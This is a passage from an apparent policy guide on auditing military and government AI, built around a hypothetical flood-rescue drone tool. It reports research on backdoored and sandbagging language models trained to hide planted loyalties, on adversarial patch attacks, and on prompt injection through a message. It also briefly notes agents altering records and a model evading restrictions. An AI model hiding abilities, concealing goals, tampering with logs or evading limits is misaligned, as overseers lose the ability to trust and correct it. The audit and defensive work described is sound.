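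The perfect score for language models needs the most careful interpretation, because every backdoor in that round worked at least 95% of the time when its trigger was present. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst were roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but the finding is worrying because an unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker. A smuggler with 20 lorries, for example, may be content if half of them get through.

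Detection also depends on where the attacker makes the planted response appear. In tests, a simple detector that reads a language model's internal activity averaged 0.998 when the response always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

Clean models also caused problems, because they can learn bad shortcuts without any tampering. A model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. The flood tool might similarly learn to treat anything orange as a life jacket, and so as a person. A detector may flag such a shortcut, but it can't establish whether anyone planted it. The supplier should fix it either way, since an adversary can exploit an accidental shortcut just as well as a deliberate backdoor.

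TrojAI did not cover AI agents, advanced reasoning models or language models with more than about seven billion parameters. The report's summary describes traditional detection as obsolete for today's largest models, which is compatible with a perfect score because the tested models were much smaller. The results are fairly encouraging for the flood tool but offer little reassurance about a commercial chatbot on a secret network.

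A review may find a backdoor that no one can remove. The program's repair methods weakened backdoors, but none could guarantee a clean model. If a ministry finds a backdoor and has kept a version of the model from before the tampering, it would do better to return to that version than to trust a repair.

### Can auditors find a planted secret?

A backdoor scan looks for a trigger, so it may miss a hidden loyalty that has no single trigger. A model may also have concealed capabilities. Researchers study these cases by building a hidden loyalty or capability into a model and asking someone else to find it.

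*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by performing worse in tests than it could. One team prepared five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people spent 160 working hours on the models and could talk to them and read their internal activity, but not train them. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging.

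The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They judged two of the five correctly, still worse than the average result of random guessing. But they found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full ability every time. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

This matters for the flood tool because a supplier could hide its ability to follow one person until the ministry's tests were over. The specialists could train a copy of the tool on one correct example of following a person, then test the copy. If it suddenly does well, the ministry should assume that a determined user could get the same result, whether or not the supplier meant to deceive anyone. The contract has to let the auditors train a copy.

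Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise, *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied scraps of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The continuations sometimes revealed behaviour that the model did not disclose in conversation.

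Tools that read the models' internals helped less than one might expect, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned it from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool helped only modestly, and stronger training against confessing removed most of that benefit.

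The agent was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better. But it had an advantage over a real reviewer because it knew that every model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had to allow for innocent models, and that was where they made most of their mistakes.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of several reference models. The researchers planted three objectives, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The comparison found internal features that clearly matched the planted objectives, and suppressing those features stopped the behaviour completely. However, the researchers used conversations in which the hidden objective was already showing, and obtaining such conversations is much of the difficulty of an audit.

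| Exercise | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Chat and model internals | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic tools | Chat | Behaviour found in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Chat, plus text for the model to continue | Behaviour found in 58.0% of attempts |
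| *Reference Feature Atlases* | Full internals, and conversations that showed the behaviour | Features matching the planted objectives |

Test results also depend on the tester's skill. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in generative AI, first alone and then with an AI assistant. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without the assistant and 14.2% with it, but 35 of the 71 never succeeded either way. If a ministry had hired one of those 35, it would have received a report showing no failures in a system that others could break.

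The auditors can test how well the specialists detect backdoors. They could give the specialists ten copies of the flood tool, after a third party has planted backdoors in three of them. If the specialists identify all three and flag none of the other seven, their failure to find a backdoor in the real tool is stronger evidence that it has none, at least of that kind.

### Attacking the whole system, indoors and out

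A hostile agency would attack the weakest part of the system, which may not be the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the military testing programme SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. A red team for the flood tool should therefore try a stolen password and a false location signal as well as painted marks and tarpaulins. If the engineers use an AI agent, the team should also try a villager's message with hidden instructions.

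DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on defences against deceptive images in an earlier programme called GARD. One danger was the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that confuses image software. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes a DARPA official warning that a sticker could make software "misclassify that tank as a school bus". Budget documents called existing defences brittle because developers had built each one against a particular attack.

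GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a public test platform, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of photographs of real patches. The page gives no success rates, so GARD's most visible legacy is better ways to test defences.

Newer experiments show that a defence can make a detector harder to fool but weaken it in other conditions. In *ARMOR* (2026), researchers put printed patches on car roofs and photographed them from above. An ordinary detector's confidence that it was seeing a car fell from 0.83 to 0.01, while that of a detector trained to resist patches fell only from 0.92 to 0.75. But when motion blurred the pictures, the resistant detector's confidence for cars without patches was 0.65, against 0.92 for the ordinary one. Drones move, so a ministry that tested only sharp pictures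 could buy a defence that made its tool worse in routine use.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences using 30 kinds of patch in different light, at distances of up to nine metres and from many angles. Scores were 30 to 50% lower when the camera faced the patch more or less directly. One defence that had done very well on digital images did worse than others in the physical test, partly because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, an error that in the flood tool would hide the families the boats are looking for.

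Few people have tried such attacks on military equipment in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to change that by building a red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. The plan covers about two years, with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar round with drones, and a final phase to write up the methods. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), organisers will give the attackers different amounts of information about the target to measure how much access matters. The attackers must also deal with several sensors at once, since a patch that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal one.

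Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to work on DARPA's SABER programme. The programme is evidence that the Pentagon recognises the problem, but DARPA does not seem to have published any results yet that would show whether it has solved it.

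Field tests also have limits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that engineers who keep adjusting a system at one test site can make it worse elsewhere, even in places its training data covered. The flood tool should therefore fly over more than one kind of valley. Flights are expensive, so there will be few. Even if the tool makes no mistakes in 12 independent flights, the same formula supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 22%. The tests are also limited to the tricks the red team has thought of.

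### Outside testers and secret networks

The supplier's engineers know the flood tool best and can test it fastest. But they tend to try the uses they designed it for, and the supplier may lose a contract if they find something serious. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to choose their own measures instead of just confirming results on tests the company selected. As in a misuse assessment, an outside red team also needs the supplier's documents, because a real spy might have stolen them.

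Testing is much harder on secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test them. The Pentagon relies heavily on the suppliers' own benchmarks. Its strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release, but a security clearance takes most of a year. A tester who applied for clearance on the day a model was released might not start work until it was out of date.

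Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for permanent test centres at universities and federally funded research institutes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already do classified evaluations, so their staff would not have to wait for clearances. The centres would repeat their attacks on each new version of a system. Congress had already authorised a protected testing environment and an evaluation team for the Pentagon, but by August both deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up neither.

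TrojAI suggests another partial answer. Outside researchers could write a backdoor detector, and cleared staff could run it on an isolated computer inside the secret network, much as NIST did, so the researchers would never see the model. Someone would still have to inspect the incoming program for malicious code and the outgoing results for secrets. This method also leaves no room for a tester to follow a hunch, so it works better for scanning a model than for attacking a whole system.

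### How people misread a pass

Officials can easily confuse approval to run a system on a government network with approval of its performance. The first, called an authority to operate, concerns the risk to the network. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it does not establish whether the system does what its supplier claims. A targeting model could receive this authority and still be poor at recognising targets. In Army evaluations from 2024, which provide the latest public figures, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

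Even a proper test for tampering supports only a narrow conclusion. By the time it reaches a minister, though, "we found no backdoor" has often become "the system is secure". The auditors can make this less likely by writing down what they did, for example:

> From March 3 to 14, two specialists tested version 3.2 with full access to the model file but not to the training data. They found no backdoor. They found two of three backdoors planted in other copies using the same methods. They did not test the tool at night. Their findings no longer apply if the model, its settings or the cameras change.

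A minister who reads that learns that the specialists missed one planted backdoor in three, and may decide to keep a coordinator checking every picture. The ministry could also ask for a night test before the next flood. A failed test is easier to interpret. The ministry has to fix the fault or stop using the tool, and may have to reopen the legal review.

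## Legal review before fielding, and the changes that reopen it

Lawyers must review the legality of a new weapon before an army fields it. The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

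More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, although the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own rules. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the duty is arguably part of customary law, which would bind even states outside the treaty, but they acknowledge that scholars debate this.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* reduces the review to three main questions. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause needless suffering? Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? Does a specific rule ban this type of weapon? A shell filled with poison gas fails the review, but a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner, because other rules forbid the shooting.

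Each state organises its own reviews, and no international body checks the results. Most governments keep their reviews secret, partly because a review may describe where a weapon performs badly. An independent reviewer who can't see the legal opinion can still ask for its date, the version of the system it covered, the use the lawyers had in mind and any conditions they attached. These details matter because an opinion on version 2 of a drone for use at sea is of little help in assessing version 5 for use over a city.

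### US Directive 3000.09, step by step

Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update to the directive, but it is apparently overdue, so the latest public text is still the January 2023 version that the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March.

A programme first has to decide whether its weapon needs the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are some systems that shoot down incoming missiles or drones under a person's supervision, and systems that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive calls for purchasing rules that make the programme record why its weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer should ask for that record early, since it may be the only explanation of why the weapon did not go through the senior review.

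A weapon that is not exempt has to pass twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the same vice chairman |
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | A demonstration with the real controls, training and doctrine |
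| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Test results, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Tampering and failure | A design that reduces both risks | Working protections, and monitoring of changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

No outsider takes part, since these officials and the members of the working group that supports them are all government employees or serving military personnel. Emil Michael, whose job includes promoting AI, is one of the first three signatories.

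A later version needs a new review if it differs "substantially" from what the officials approved, including in the countermeasures it is likely to face. If an enemy learns to fool a weapon's camera with painted patches, the weapon may need a new review even though its code hasn't changed.

The directive does not define "substantially". The armed service that owns the weapon first judges whether a change meets that threshold, and it can ask the working group for advice. The comparison is with the version the officials approved, rather than the most recent one, so a service cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small steps. The services must also obtain a legal review when they modify a semi-autonomous weapon, even though such weapons do not go to the senior officials.

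In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but the separate legal review is still required. The directive sets no end date for the waiver. The White House memorandum is stricter about suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency that needs to keep such a supplier can get an exception for at most a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Waivers for autonomous weapons should have at least the same time limit and reporting requirement.

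It is hard to tell how well these reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The department may have built nothing that needed it, or programmes may have designed their weapons to stay exempt. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the 2023 update.

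Officials also describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law. The bill would require weapons to record how they selected targets and to give operators a way to stop them, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, though the requirements for supervision and manual control partly do. The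 bill would also have the Pentagon's chief test office check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes to the directive but not for an overhaul. The missed deadline may therefore be good news if officials are using the time to fix the gaps. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the rewrite because he expected the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

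### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has joined the Protocol, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out its Article 36 reviews. Since November 2024 the ministry has also had further rules for AI, set out in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936).

These rules apply to the ministry's development and use of AI in general. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* summarises the requirements. AI must comply with national and international law and meet five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. The flood tool would therefore come under JSP 936 from the start, although the American directive would not cover it.

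It is also easier to identify who is responsible. UK Defence Journal reported that every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. It makes sense for a reviewer to contact these officers first, but they work for the organisations they check, and the main public account of their progress, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), is self-reported.

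As evidence, JSP 936 calls for work on quality, safety, security and assurance (documented reasons to trust the system). The law firm Burges Salmon describes a companion handbook that shows developers and suppliers how to provide assurance. The handbook covers a system from design to retirement, on the principle that its risks change and someone must manage them continuously. Outsiders will struggle to check the scoring because the public has not had access to Part 2 of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reviewed Part 1's requirements and found practical difficulties in applying them.

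A continuous duty can cover changes that nobody thought to include in a list of triggers. But because it sets no particular day for a review, the review may never happen. The data office, the IT department and the contracting officer who each widened the flood tool's use could all have believed that someone else was managing the risk. A British project team would do well to also agree on specific changes that require it to go back to the senior officer before going ahead.

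### Could Lavender and Gospel pass a weapons review?

A government can classify a program that recommends targets as an intelligence tool, because the program does no physical damage itself, and never submit it for weapons review. Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, which a state could reasonably read as including targeting software, but the treaty does not settle the point.

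Extending the American directive to software might not close this gap. CSIS's proposed definition would cover a program that orders strikes by itself, but apparently not one that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which is the usual arrangement today. Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from both weapons and systems that recommend targets, which suggests that at least some in Congress see the two as parts of the same problem.

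Two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, show how much the answer matters. Gospel recommended buildings as targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although a sample had suggested that about 10% of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

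Assaad and Dorsey nevertheless think both systems could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria of a weapons review. They think the problem was less the systems' design than how the military used them to produce targets at great speed and scale.

If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour a name, it would take about nine years. The software is the same in both cases, so a lawyer who examined only the software would give the same opinion on both.

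Assaad and Dorsey want legal checks throughout the targeting process, as staff develop a target, validate it, attack it and assess the result. Lawyers would get involved when the military plans the system, and review it again as the software or its use changes. Assaad and Dorsey call Maven's move from video analysis to targeting "intention creep", and a review of the video analysis might not cover targeting.

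Military lawyers have some good replies. The Protocol's negotiators recorded that a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A lawyer in the capital also cannot judge whether an attack two years later would kill too many civilians for its military value, because only the commander and the legal adviser on duty can know facts such as who is inside a building. The official who spoke to NOTUS said more broadly that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If every tool that contributes to an attack needed a weapons review, maps and radios would need one too.

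These replies rebut the idea that a review could approve or forbid strikes in advance. They are less convincing for Lavender, because 20-second checks, if the reports are accurate, were routine, and a lawyer does not need to foresee a misuse that is already routine. The adviser on duty also sees only one strike at a time. Each name may look plausible, and only someone who examines hundreds of them will discover that one in ten is wrong.

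A modest solution would be to review the software together with the written procedure for using it. The lawyers would approve a maximum error rate, a minimum time for each check and a maximum number of targets per staff member, and breaching any of these limits would reopen the review. The review would exclude maps and radios, which aren't used to nominate people to be killed. It could not restrain an army that ignored its conditions, and Assaad and Dorsey themselves see Gaza as a wider failure to follow the laws of war.

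### When military software does police work

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it applies whether the user is a soldier or a contractor.

If someone uses such a system for anything else, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. Its preamble gives humanitarian work, law enforcement and public security as examples, and makes whoever uses the system that way responsible for compliance. A supplier that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must also comply.

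If the flood tool belonged to an EU country, the EU's AI Act would probably cover it from the beginning, because rescuing families from roofs is humanitarian work even when army engineers run the tool. This need not be a great burden, since the Act places its heaviest duties on uses it considers high-risk. Using the tool to recognise or identify people at the border would be one of those uses. By changing the tool's purpose, the border unit could also take on many of a manufacturer's duties, including managing risks, keeping technical records and arranging human oversight. The EU is still phasing in parts of the Act, so a reviewer has to check which duties apply at the time of the review.

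The rules are stricter still when police identify people by their faces or bodies. The Act bans doing this with live video of public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes, and these uses normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. Police searches of stored pictures need a link to a crime or a missing person, which a search for a government critic would lack. The analyst might get around the biometric rules by following the man's red coat instead of his face, which is one reason a scope statement should forbid following individuals by any method.

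The more serious weakness is the phrase "national security", because a government could describe the search for the critic that way and argue that the Act does not apply. In cases about telephone and internet data, the EU's highest court has held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But the AI Act explicitly excludes national security, and it isn't clear how far the court's reasoning would apply. The reviewer should ask who classified the search as national security, and whether they did so before it took place.

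### Six changes to the flood tool

Suppose the ministry proposes six changes to the tool it originally approved. The auditors could treat them like this:

| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Retest every time; reopen the review if the version adds a function or fails an agreed limit | Most updates fix small faults, but one of them taught the tool to recognise the same person twice |
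| New country | Reopen the legal review and test again | The flood-relief act stops at the border, and the roofs may look different |
| New user | Update the list for other flood engineers; reopen for anyone with another job | A border analyst has different powers and wants different things from the pictures |
| Person search | Reopen the whole review | People who only risked a late boat now risk arrest |
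| Automatic alerts | Test with the staff who will receive them; reopen if an alert replaces the coordinator's check | The tool would begin to decide where boats go |
| Link to a strike system | Reopen everything and add a weapons review | A mistake could kill someone |

A new model version is the most common change, so the limit for reopening the review should leave no room for argument. Suppose the approved version missed 5% of the people in its test pictures, and the ministry agrees to reopen the review if a later version misses more than 7%. The next three versions miss 6%, 7% and 8%. Each looks acceptable beside its predecessor because it is only one percentage point worse, but the third is three points worse than the approved version and exceeds the limit. Each test should use 1,000 new pictures of people, so that the supplier can't have trained on them. With that many pictures, a model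 no worse than the approved one would exceed the limit by chance in fewer than one test in 200.

Using the tool in a new country reopens the review, but a neighbour whose dam has burst will want it the same day. The minister could lend it for two weeks with the neighbour's written consent. During that time, lawyers would find out who may keep pictures of foreign citizens, and engineers would compare the tool's list with what crews find. The review would have to finish before the loan became permanent.

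Person search is the hardest case, because it could do a lot of good. Parents whose child has disappeared in a flood would want the tool to look for that child, and it would be cruel to refuse because an analyst might use the same search to find a critic. The review could approve a narrow version, in which a family supplies the photograph, the coordinator runs the search, and the tool deletes the photograph after 72 hours. The border unit would have no access. The review should not approve a general search box with an instruction to use it responsibly.

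Automatic alerts may be harmless by comparison if they only tell the coordinator to look at a picture sooner. But if the army has three boats and an alert sends the nearest one without anyone checking, a false alarm that takes 40 minutes to investigate leaves a third of the fleet unavailable to everyone else for that time. Staff may also stop looking at pictures that set off no alert, so the test has to measure how many people the coordinator and the tool miss together.

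The strike link needs a new review even if it only passes information in one direction. Engineers trained the tool to find people in danger, and it is best at finding people such as someone waving both arms on a roof. That training does not help it tell fighters from civilians. The American directive might not require a legal review if the software counted as decision support. The auditors should ignore that label and recommend against the link unless the ministry can show, from tests designed for this purpose, that the tool can support a lawful choice of target.

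Changes can also matter more together than separately. A second group of engineers, alerts for the coordinator and an extra district might each count as minor. But if all three are introduced in the same month, one coordinator could receive twice as many alerts about places where nobody has tested the system. The ministry should assess them as one change.

### Making the supplier and the ministry keep to the triggers

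*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts its discussion of weapons reviews from the familiar complaint that battlefield technology changes faster than armies do. A re-review trigger is of little use if the lawyers hear about a new version only after it has been running for a month. The purchase contract is the best place to prevent this, because it can bar the supplier from installing anything until the review is over.

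Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that armed forces settle "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before inviting bids. The contract then determines what the supplier has to deliver and prove, and who is accountable if it fails. They also want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing methods, so that suppliers can design systems to meet them instead of making expensive repairs later. Assaad and Dorsey would likewise make proof of legal compliance a condition of purchase.

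For the flood tool, a contract might contain these conditions:

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of an update, lists every new function and provides a copy for testing.
- The update stays switched off until the official named in the scope statement approves it. A contracting officer cannot do so.
- The supplier leaves person recognition out of the delivered version altogether, since a determined user may find a function that is only hidden in a menu.
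- The old version remains available and supported during a review, so that the engineers never have to choose between an unreviewed tool and none.
- The same terms bind subcontractors and resellers.
- The ministry holds back a tenth of the annual fee until the auditors confirm that the installed version is the approved one.

Urgent security repairs need an exception, because a known weakness should not stay open for 30 days. The supplier could install such a repair at once if it changed nothing else, and the auditors would test it within a week.

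US policy already partly supports this approach. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This was a response to fears about suppliers, but it also gives agencies a reason to refuse silent updates. However, it does not require the approving official to consult a lawyer, and a government officer had approved the update that added person recognition to the flood tool. An automatic expiry date should be compatible with the memorandum as long as the government, not the supplier, controls it.

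Goussac and Boulanin give several reasons why these clauses are hard to write: too few officials have the technical knowledge to question suppliers, companies keep details of their products secret, and AI keeps changing after delivery. They also struggled to establish how governments carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up purchasing, so there is little public evidence about which clauses work.

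Even a well-drafted clause may go unenforced, because the contract binds only the ministry and the supplier, and both may want the change. If the ministry likes having the border unit on the system and the supplier earns money from each account, neither has any reason to enforce the clause against the other. The supplier should therefore have to send every update notice to the national audit office on the same day it sends it to the ministry, and neither side should be able to waive a trigger without the parliamentary committee's agreement.

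## Monitoring a system in use for departures from scope

The audit office learns from update notices when the supplier changes the flood tool, but not when people start using the same software differently. For example, an analyst who has an engineer's password can use the engineer's account without any change to the software. To detect such changes in use, the auditors need a record of daily activity and a way to pick out the few entries worth reading.

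### What to record

The log should contain at least six things for each request. An entry for the border analyst's search might look like this:

| Record | Example entry | What the auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Border analyst 14, at 3:07 a.m., on an office computer | The list of permitted users, and the analyst's shifts |
| Stated purpose | "Find man in red coat" | Whether the scope statement allows it |
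| Data touched | 2,140 pictures, 600 of them taken when there was no flood | The permitted places and dates |
| Output | Nine pictures, with a confidence score for each | What the analyst learned |
| Action taken | Location sent to a border patrol | Whether the search led to a boat or an arrest |
| Model version | 3.4, with its fingerprint | Whether this was the approved version |

The stated purpose is useful mainly because the auditors can compare it with the rest of the entry. If an analyst types "people in danger" and then opens 600 pictures of a dry valley, the auditors should ask why. The action is the hardest part to record. The ministry can link the log to the rescue desk's boat records, but neither will show what the analyst did if they copy a location onto paper and phone a patrol.

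The ministry has to delete the pictures after 30 days, but the log can keep a digital fingerprint of each one. If a copy later turns up in a police file, the auditors can use the log to prove that it came from the tool and find out who opened it.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) similarly proposes that military AI systems in general should feed a continuous archive of what they did, how decisions unfolded and what their operators entered. The essay presents this as a principle and reports no trial of it.

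### Who holds the log

The ministry needs a working copy of the log to fix faults, but it should not hold the only copy, since its staff are under review. The simplest arrangement is to send every entry to the audit office as the system creates it. If the entries are too secret to leave the building, the auditors can collect cryptographic fingerprints of them instead.

Each new fingerprint is calculated from the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

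fingerprint 101 = code calculated from (entry 101 + fingerprint 100)

If somebody changes entry 40, fingerprint 40 and every later fingerprint change too. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the auditors should collect the latest fingerprint every evening and keep it in their own office. If the ministry later hands over a log that produces a different fingerprint for any of those evenings, the auditors know that somebody altered it, though not who or why.

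With this method, an administrator can still alter entries made since the last collection, and the chain cannot show actions that the software never logged. To look for missing entries, the auditors could run 20 searches of their own, using every search box, filter and export button in the tool, then check that all 20 appear in the log.

An AI agent that uses the tool should not have permission to edit the log. In simulated tests, Anthropic has found agents altering records.

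### Flags, samples and interviews

Nobody can read every entry in a busy system, so auditors usually combine three methods.

Automatic flagging compares each entry with rules or learned patterns. It can catch a request from a border account or a search outside a flooded district within seconds, and the software can block the request before it does harm. But it misses whatever its designers did not think of. If the analyst borrows an engineer's account during a real flood and types a plausible purpose, the entry may not break any rule.

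Random sampling can reveal unexpected uses, because a person reads entries that no rule has picked out. It also lets the auditors estimate how common out-of-scope use is. But, like random testing for backdoors, it is poor at finding rare events. If 100 requests in a million are out of scope, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including even one.

In interviews, auditors can learn why someone ran a search and what happened afterwards. An engineer may mention that the whole team shares one password, which would make the log's user column nearly worthless. But people forget or lie, and those who know they have broken a rule have the most reason to lie. It helps to ask about specific log entries soon after they are recorded.

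### An alarm for slow growth

Suppose 1% of requests in the first month fall outside the scope statement, mostly through honest mistakes, such as an engineer opening pictures from the next district. The ministry accepts 1% as the baseline. Out-of-scope use then grows by 0.2 percentage points a month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

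An alarm that sounds when the out-of-scope share of requests rises by more than 1 percentage point in a month never sounds, even after two years, when more than one request in 20 is out of scope. Nor does an alarm that sounds only when a month's figure is double the average of the previous three. An alarm set at 2%, twice the approved baseline, sounds in month six. As with new model versions, the comparison has to be with the approved figure.

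These dates assume that the auditors classify every request correctly. If they check 500 random requests a month and raise an alarm when they find ten that are out of scope, the date of the alarm will vary by chance. They have about an 86% chance of at least one alarm by month six. Even with no growth, they have roughly a 30% chance of a false alarm in any year. This false alarm rate is tolerable if the first response to an alarm is to read a larger sample.

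A single percentage can also hide out-of-scope use by a small unit. If the tool handles 10,000 requests a month and the border analyst makes 50 of them, all out of scope, that analyst adds only half a percentage point to the total. The auditors should therefore calculate the percentage for each unit. They should also track the number of out-of-scope requests, because if use of the tool grows tenfold and the share stays at 1%, ten times as many people may be affected.

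### Why most alerts are false

Now suppose that a much larger system, with 2,000 users, receives a million requests, of which 100 are out of scope. A detector catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly flags 1% of the in-scope ones. It produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 106 is real. It also misses five out-of-scope requests.

At five minutes an alert, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. That would give most of the culprits plenty of time to continue. After so many false alerts, staff might also dismiss the real ones without much thought.

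Reducing the false alerts helps far more than catching the last five requests would:

| Permitted requests wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 49% |

One way to reduce the alerts to a manageable number is to run a second detector on them. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, which one person can check in two days. In practice the two will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the result would be worse.

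The auditors can also group alerts by user. If the 9,999 false alerts are spread evenly, each of the 2,000 users has about five. An analyst with 60 stands out, and the auditors can start with that analyst.

Even the original detector is much better than checking requests at random. A reviewer who read 10,094 random requests would expect to find one that was out of scope, while the same number of alerts includes 95. But it would be a mistake to treat an alert as proof, or to suspend everyone whose requests trigger one.

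A rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some AI systems. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's figures, the company's monitoring found that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

### What auditors found in the FBI's searches

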